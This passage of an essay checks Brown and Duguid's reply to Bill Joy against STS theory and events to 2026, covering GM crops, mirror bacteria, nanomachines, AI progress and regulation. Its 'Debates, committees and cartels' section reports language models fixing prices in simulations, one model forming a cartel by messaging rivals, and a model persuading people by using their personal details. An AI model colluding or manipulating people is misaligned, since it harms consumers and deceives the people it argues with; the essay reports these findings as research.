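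Congress's later action on nanotechnology supports Brown and Duguid better than anything in their own article. In 2003 a House committee held a hearing on the technology's social effects, with testimony from Kurzweil, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and the STS scholar Langdon Winner. The law that followed required research centres to address ethical and social concerns, and called for citizens' panels and other public discussions. Bennett and Sarewitz saw this as a response to the debate that had begun around the time of Joy's essay. Here a warning did lead to new institutions, as Brown and Duguid had said it could. But most of the law was about speeding up nanotechnology, and the rest was partly due to chance. The clause on public participation was included because one Democratic representative wanted it in exchange for her support.

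Sarewitz and Woodhouse, in *Small Is Powerful*, agree with Brown and Duguid that technology and society coevolve, but they do not share their view of Joy. Their example of coevolution is the mechanical cotton picker, which spread quickly because plantation owners feared the civil rights movement. They consider Joy's predictions no less reasonable than the promoters' promises, and worth special attention because the harm he described would outweigh any likely benefit. They add that he had no research grant at stake, yet researchers "mobilized like antibodies to neutralize him".

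Crow and Sarewitz, in *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, went further and treated coevolution as something society had yet to achieve. They described an innovation hitting society, society reacting, and the reaction setting off further changes, "like billiards". They wanted the parts to adjust to one another continually, as in an ecosystem, but wrote, "We are not there yet." If governments have mostly failed to achieve this, as the English government did during industrialisation, then Joy's complaint about missing brakes was partly right.

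### Four ideas from science and technology studies

*The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, the 1987 collection to which Brown and Duguid referred their readers, shows how far the field could support their reply. In its best-known chapter, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker trace the development of the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous because it threw its riders. Mechanics alone did not settle what a good bicycle was. The groups disagreed for years, and designers tried many forms before the low, chain-driven one won general acceptance.

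The method works backwards from a known result. It is well suited to showing that a technology could have turned out differently, which is all Brown and Duguid needed to answer a forecast that allowed only one outcome, but it cannot predict which outcome will follow. It also works best when people have time to argue over successive models, and a pathogen that spreads on its first release leaves no time for that.

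Thomas Hughes, another of the collection's editors, offered a better way to judge when society can intervene. He studied electric power systems and found that they gain "momentum" as they grow, because investors have money in them, engineers have built careers on them, and the plants and cables are expensive to replace. A young system is therefore easier to shape than an old one. Hughes was not a determinist, since he denied that even a mature system becomes fully autonomous, but his account explains how something people built can come to feel like the juggernaut Joy described. It also weakens the April article's reassurance that worries about robots were premature, because robots would be harder to redirect once they were established.

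Winner had examined that feeling at length in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought that societies mostly drift into technological change without choosing it, and that organisations adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have, a process he called reverse adaptation. This is a serious problem for anyone counting on institutions to restrain a technology, because an institution that has adapted to it will tend to protect it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. Winner even suggested disconnecting some technologies. His proposal resembles relinquishment, but the disconnection would be temporary, and its purpose would be to find out what had come to depend on them.

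In a 1993 essay, Langdon Winner criticized the social constructivists for studying only the groups that had a say in a technology's design. He said they neglected the groups that had no say, as well as the technology's effects once it was in use. Brown and Duguid's list of forces that restrain technology has a similar gap, since courts, markets and protests work better for people with money or votes.

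Sheila Jasanoff's idea of co-production, which Bennett and Sarewitz cite, goes further than coevolution. Coevolution suggests two separate things that influence each other. Jasanoff argues that people settle what they know about the world and how they will live together in it through the same act. When scientists in the quarrel over nanobots dismissed self-replication as science fiction, they were making a claim about chemistry, but they were also deciding which fears a federal programme had to take seriously and who counted as an expert. Brown and Duguid did some of this too when they sorted Joy's dangers into near and distant ones.

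### When rivals leave no choice

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made the argument that should trouble Brown and Duguid most. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), published in a leading STS journal, he complained that scholars used "determinism" mainly as a term of abuse. He proposed a mechanism by which technological determinism could be partly true, which he called military-economic adaptationism. In his account, societies compete, and those that adopt a technology giving them a military or economic advantage tend to conquer, outgrow or intimidate those that refuse it. Others copy the winners to avoid that fate. Each society may be free to choose, and many may dislike the technology, but competition removes that choice over time.

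Dafoe thought the constructivists were partly right. A historian who studies a technology up close sees quarrels, accidents and alternatives, but the broad direction of change can look much less open over centuries and across many states. Both views may be accurate at their own scale, and how far competition determines that direction depends on how intense the competition is.

His argument explains the nuclear record better than Brown and Duguid's does. A country that stopped ordering reactors could burn coal or gas instead without exposing itself to invasion, so protest and high costs were enough to slow the industry. Nuclear weapons came out of the same physics and also met decades of protest, but the main rivals kept them. South Africa did dismantle its bombs, around 1990, as the threats it had built them against were receding. More's point about disarming the responsible is an early and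 cruder version of the same argument. The argument also weakens the case for relinquishment, which needs every serious competitor to hold back.

STS scholars have answers to this, and some are good. Competition rewards what works in war or trade, but people have to decide what "working" means. Donald MacKenzie showed in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that American nuclear missiles became extremely precise because particular engineers, officers and laboratories fought for precision against people who thought it unnecessary, not as a natural result of the arms race. So competition may force states to have missiles while leaving open what kind. That choice is real, but it is a small one if the worry is about having missiles at all.

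In 1995, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing the work and cannot fully write down. If a generation stopped designing bombs, some of that skill would disappear and later builders would have to recover it. A technology can therefore be partly uninvented, which is the field's best support for relinquishment. This argument would be weakest in the cases Joy feared most, where he expected the knowledge to exist as data that anyone could copy.

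States can also agree to compete less, as they did in the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. A treaty can lower the pressure to compete only if each side can tell whether the others are complying. Dafoe's mechanism moves the problem from the single society of Brown and Duguid's examples to relations among rivals, where restraints are fewer and weaker, though it does not prove that society is powerless.

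### The argument returns with AI

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that takes much the same position against newer forecasts. They called AI "normal" because they expected it to change the world slowly, over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They explicitly rejected technological determinism and argued that a laboratory improvement has to become a product, then people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to gain the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Regulation slows this process further in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

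Their policy advice also resembles Brown and Duguid's. They opposed keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they feared would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and preferred resilience, meaning stronger defences where an attack would land. Brown and Duguid had likewise wanted to change the environment a replicator needs. The resemblance more likely comes from a shared source than from direct influence. The economist Paul David, whose work on the QWERTY keyboard Brown and Duguid cited, also wrote the classic account of why factories were slow to electrify.

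The main reply came in July 2025 from Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within years. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued that adoption was already moving faster than institutions, because professionals were using chatbots at work without waiting for approval. The group's more basic objection was that the dangerous step may not require adoption. If AI systems take over AI research inside a company, they could improve very quickly before the public has bought, regulated or protested against anything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this, partly because they expected the need for real-world testing to slow such progress too.

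Joy's self-copying microbes had posed the same problem for Brown and Duguid. In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint statement of what they agreed on. They accepted that AI would behave as a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that those systems would not behave as one if they came soon. They also agreed that a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI research would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

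## Their forecasts for genes, nanotechnology and robots, checked against events to 2026

Most of Brown and Duguid's forecasts about Joy's three technologies can now be checked. They underestimated genetically modified crops, were right about molecular machines, and were badly wrong about what computers could learn.

### Modified crops

Brown and Duguid called genetic engineering the "clearest example" of society redirecting a technology. They wrote that early in 1999 it had looked like "an unstoppable force". A year later the grain company Cargill faced protests in poor countries against its patents, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and food producers were struggling with consumer boycotts. In the 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid added StarLink, a modified maize that American regulators had approved only for animals but that had got into human food. Its maker, Aventis, had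 earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. They quoted a supporter of modified food who thought the business was "dead", but they said only that nobody agreed about its future.

The business recovered. Farmers planted 44.2 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and 90 million in 2005, according to *Biotech Crop Highlights in 2018* (2020), a fact sheet from ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology. ISAAA counted 218.71 million hectares in 31 countries for 2024, according to Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors the industry, gives a lower total of 209.8 million. On either count, the area is nearly five times what it was when the April article came out. In the United States, modified varieties covered 25 per cent of maize land in 2000, according to USDA's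 *Adoption of genetically engineered corn in the United States, by trait, 2000–24*, and now cover more than 90 per cent.

Brown and Duguid had noticed a real slowdown. Farmers added only 4.3 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2000, against 12.1 million the year before, but by 2004 the yearly increase was larger than in 1999. Protest in poor countries did not hold the crops back for long either. Developing countries have planted more of them than industrialised countries since 2012, and had 57 per cent of the total in 2024, according to ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026).

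Opposition to genetically modified crops probably did more to influence which ones farmers grow than to stop the technology. ISAAA (2026) reports that soybeans, maize, cotton and canola still dominate, and much of that harvest becomes animal feed, oil, fuel or cloth. Farmers grow hardly any modified wheat or rice, which people eat more directly.

Europe resisted genetically modified crops longest. The European Union passed its law on modified organisms in 2001, and its farmers today grow only one modified crop, a maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted easier rules for some gene-edited plants. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that a plant will count as ordinary if its genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, once officials have verified this. Plants with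 more complex changes, or with genes from species they could not breed with, stay under the older law, which requires risk assessment and labelling.

At the Parliament's request, the easier category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. American maize growers widely adopted both traits. The European Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, five years after it proposed them.

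The protesters' clearest success was against sterile seeds. Monsanto pledged in October 1999 not to sell them, and in 2000 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a de facto moratorium. According to ETC Group (2006), a campaign group that opposed the seeds, Monsanto later weakened its pledge and no longer ruled them out for non-food crops. Still, no company has sold them. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a review of ways to stop modified genes from spreading, attributes this partly to public opposition to seed that farmers could not save and replant.

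But sterile seeds would also have stopped modified plants from reproducing, and self-replication was what Joy feared most. The protesters had good reason to defend farmers, but in doing so they helped block a technical safeguard. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* suggests that such controversies may have made companies reluctant to build biological limits into other engineered organisms.

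### Mirror bacteria

Joy's real fear about genetics was an engineered disease, and the area planted with soybeans is not evidence about that risk. Mirror bacteria are a much better test. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one. All known life has right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would have all such molecules reversed, and nobody has built one yet.

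In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying to create mirror life. Their *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), accompanied a 299-page technical report. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that the immune systems of people, animals and crops might fail against a mirror bacterium, antibiotics might not work, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognise it.

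Mirror bacteria are a hard case for Brown and Duguid's hope that society can control a replicator through its environment. The seaweed they discuss had no predators in its new home, but a mirror bacterium might have none anywhere. It would struggle to find food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the lack of predators might let it spread anyway, and that someone could engineer it to digest ordinary nutrients.

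Some of the 38 had worked on creating mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was trying to make a mirror cell, but "changed track" after studying the risks, according to Common Dreams. Joy had asked scientists to do this. Brown and Duguid had thought individual refusal too weak a defence, and they have a point here too, because Adamala and the others did more than refuse. They called for a moratorium until there was "compelling evidence for reassurance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. They also set up meetings through a new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt a mirror organism.

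The restraint seems to have lasted so far. Ireland wrote in July 2026 that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms, and that experts thought making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because no company was selling mirror organisms and the scientists asked their colleagues to give up very little. Work on mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, can continue. The proposal is therefore closer to the "fine-grained" relinquishment Kurzweil favoured than to Joy's. Allowing this work also makes the boundary hard to draw. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has warned that progress on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch could together make a mirror cell possible.

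The response was slow as well. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, notes that a letter in *Science* warned of the danger in 1992 and an article in *Wired* did so again in 2010. Funders in Europe, the United States and China nevertheless paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Scientists had 32 years to respond only because mirror life was so difficult to create. Signatories of a later joint statement against creating it, writing for Think Global Health, argued that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments needed to make it lasting policy. A way to check compliance would help, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November on a possible method for detecting mirror organisms.

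### Molecular machines

Brown and Duguid wrote in April 2000 that nobody had laid out a detailed route from simulated nanodevices to practical ones, and that useful systems were "probably decades away". Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely by about 2020, but it had not happened by 2026.

The nearest things to an assembler are the folded-DNA devices that Feng Zhou and colleagues described in *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (2023). These devices pick up parts, hold them in position and join them into copies of themselves. They cannot do this unless researchers supply ready-made parts and control the temperature and ultraviolet light that drive each cycle. Ralph Merkle's remark about "carefully controlled artificial environments", on which Brown and Duguid relied in 2001, still describes the field.

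Brown and Duguid's accuracy on timing depends on what counts as a useful nano system. The fatty particles that carry the genetic material in the 2020 Covid vaccines are nanotechnology, and they arrived two decades after the forecast. But they are not machines and cannot copy themselves.

Assemblers stalled because the chemistry was very hard, not because society held them back. The US government has spent more than $40 billion on nanotechnology since 2001, and no country banned work on assemblers. Drexler himself lost interest in free-living replicators, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that a molecular factory would not need them. Nanotechnology therefore supports Brown and Duguid's complaint that futurists treat every step after the first as trivial, but it provides no evidence that society slows dangerous technologies.

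### What machines learned

Brown and Duguid wrote in the April article that robots suffered from an "inability to learn in any significant way" and would lack common sense "for a long time to come". They said computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. In the chapter they changed "about as far" to "almost as far".

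"A long time" is defensible, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The rest of the forecast has held up poorly. Language models hold conversations, write software and prove theorems far beyond any child's ability, and they learned to do so. Neural networks, the method behind them, were already decades old in 2000, so the field was closer to such systems than it seemed.

Brown and Duguid based their forecast for robots on the view that robots' greatest handicap was the lack of a social existence, because people learn to speak and think by living among others. Language models have since learned to speak without living among people, by training on an enormous quantity of text that people had written to and for one another. The models still depended on society for that text, but Brown and Duguid missed that a machine could learn from the record of social life without taking part in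 it. A child still needs far fewer words than a model to learn a language, and most models stop learning when their training ends.

Brown and Duguid also expected software agents to complement people rather than compete with them, because agents were poor at work that called for judgement or initiative. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents still fail at most of these projects, but they clearly compete with professionals on the rest.

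The forecast has held up better for robots with bodies. To support it, Brown and Duguid cited a poll from Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT in September 2000. Experts there collectively rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five.

That is a remarkably confident answer to a question about "eventually", and it doesn't include the experts' reasons. Rodney Brooks, who gave the opening talk, also believed that robots would never take over, but his reason was hardly comforting. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) argued that people would merge with their technology, leaving no purely human "us" to displace. He was more modest about forecasts at the conference, where he said of the uses of robots in 20 years that "we're probably completely wrong", according to MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their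 creations' future* (2000).

Roboticists remain cautious. At a more recent debate, 80 per cent of an audience of 3,000 said that robots would not replace human workers soon, according to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. Google DeepMind had shown a two-armed robot tying shoelaces in 2024, but the expert interviewed in the article said humanoids still could not tie a shoe or chop vegetables, so the difficulty now seems to be doing such tasks reliably.

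Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, dismissed Joy for a more social reason. He did not think society was "willing to invest billions of dollars" in robots that exceed human abilities, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. Companies now invest hundreds of billions a year in AI, and several of them openly aim to exceed human abilities, so markets have sped up the work Reddy assumed they would slow.

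### Debates, committees and cartels

Brown and Duguid ended their discussion of robots by saying that artificial life would be more a metaphor for society than a threat to it, at least until machines could hold debates, attend classes, sing in choirs, sit through committee meetings, join unions, form cartels, pass laws and call constitutional conventions. In the chapter, they added reaching an agreement and designing a lab, and specified that machines would have to do these things "among themselves". They were surely joking a little, but the list can be used as a test.

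Machines can debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people argue online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the cases where one side did better. Machines can also pass a course. For *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Gokul Puthumanaillam and Melkior Ornik gave ChatGPT the work for a semester of undergraduate engineering, and it earned a B, slightly below the class average. Music software can generate the sound of a choir from a line of text.

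Committee meetings turned out to be a useful way to organise AI agents. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Kyle Swanson and colleagues had one agent act as lead scientist, choosing a team of specialist agents and holding meetings with them, while another agent criticised their ideas. The team designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and two of them bound better to newer variants of the Covid virus in laboratory tests. The agents came close to designing a lab as well as the nanobodies. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a much larger team, in which dozens of agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof about 15,000 pages long.

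Collusion between language models is the most worrying development. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market and told them to seek long-run profit. The models could not talk to one another and were not told to collude, but they soon settled on prices above the competitive level. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its rivals and formed a cartel by getting them to agree to fix prices.

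AI systems have done parts of the work of passing a law. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed AI agents in the video game *Minecraft* under a constitution that included a tax. The agents voted to change the constitution, but the experimenters had arranged the vote. In 2023, human councillors in Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a city ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted, and most of them did not know who had written it.

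No machine has joined a union, passed a law that binds anyone outside a simulation, or summoned a constitutional convention. These acts depend much more on legal standing, which people have so far withheld from machines, than on ability. That gives Brown and Duguid some support, since institutions can keep machines out of a legislature. But forming a cartel or making a persuasive argument requires no one's permission. Brown and Duguid's list was also a poor guide to danger, because it omits the most harmful things a machine might do, such as helping someone design a pathogen.

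### The speed of rules

Brown and Duguid foresaw an important legal problem. They wrote in the chapter that software agents blur the legal line between acting for someone and acting alone, so people would need to know who was responsible when an agent caused harm. A Canadian tribunal settled a small case of this kind in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, but legislators are still arguing about the larger cases.

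More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT came out. The European Union proposed its AI Act early, in April 2021, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its obligations start in stages. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026.

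The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
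- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the brakes Joy said were missing, and its liability rule would answer the question Brown and Duguid raised in 2001. It has one Republican backer. The draft allows 18 months before most of its measures start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028. By comparison, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months.
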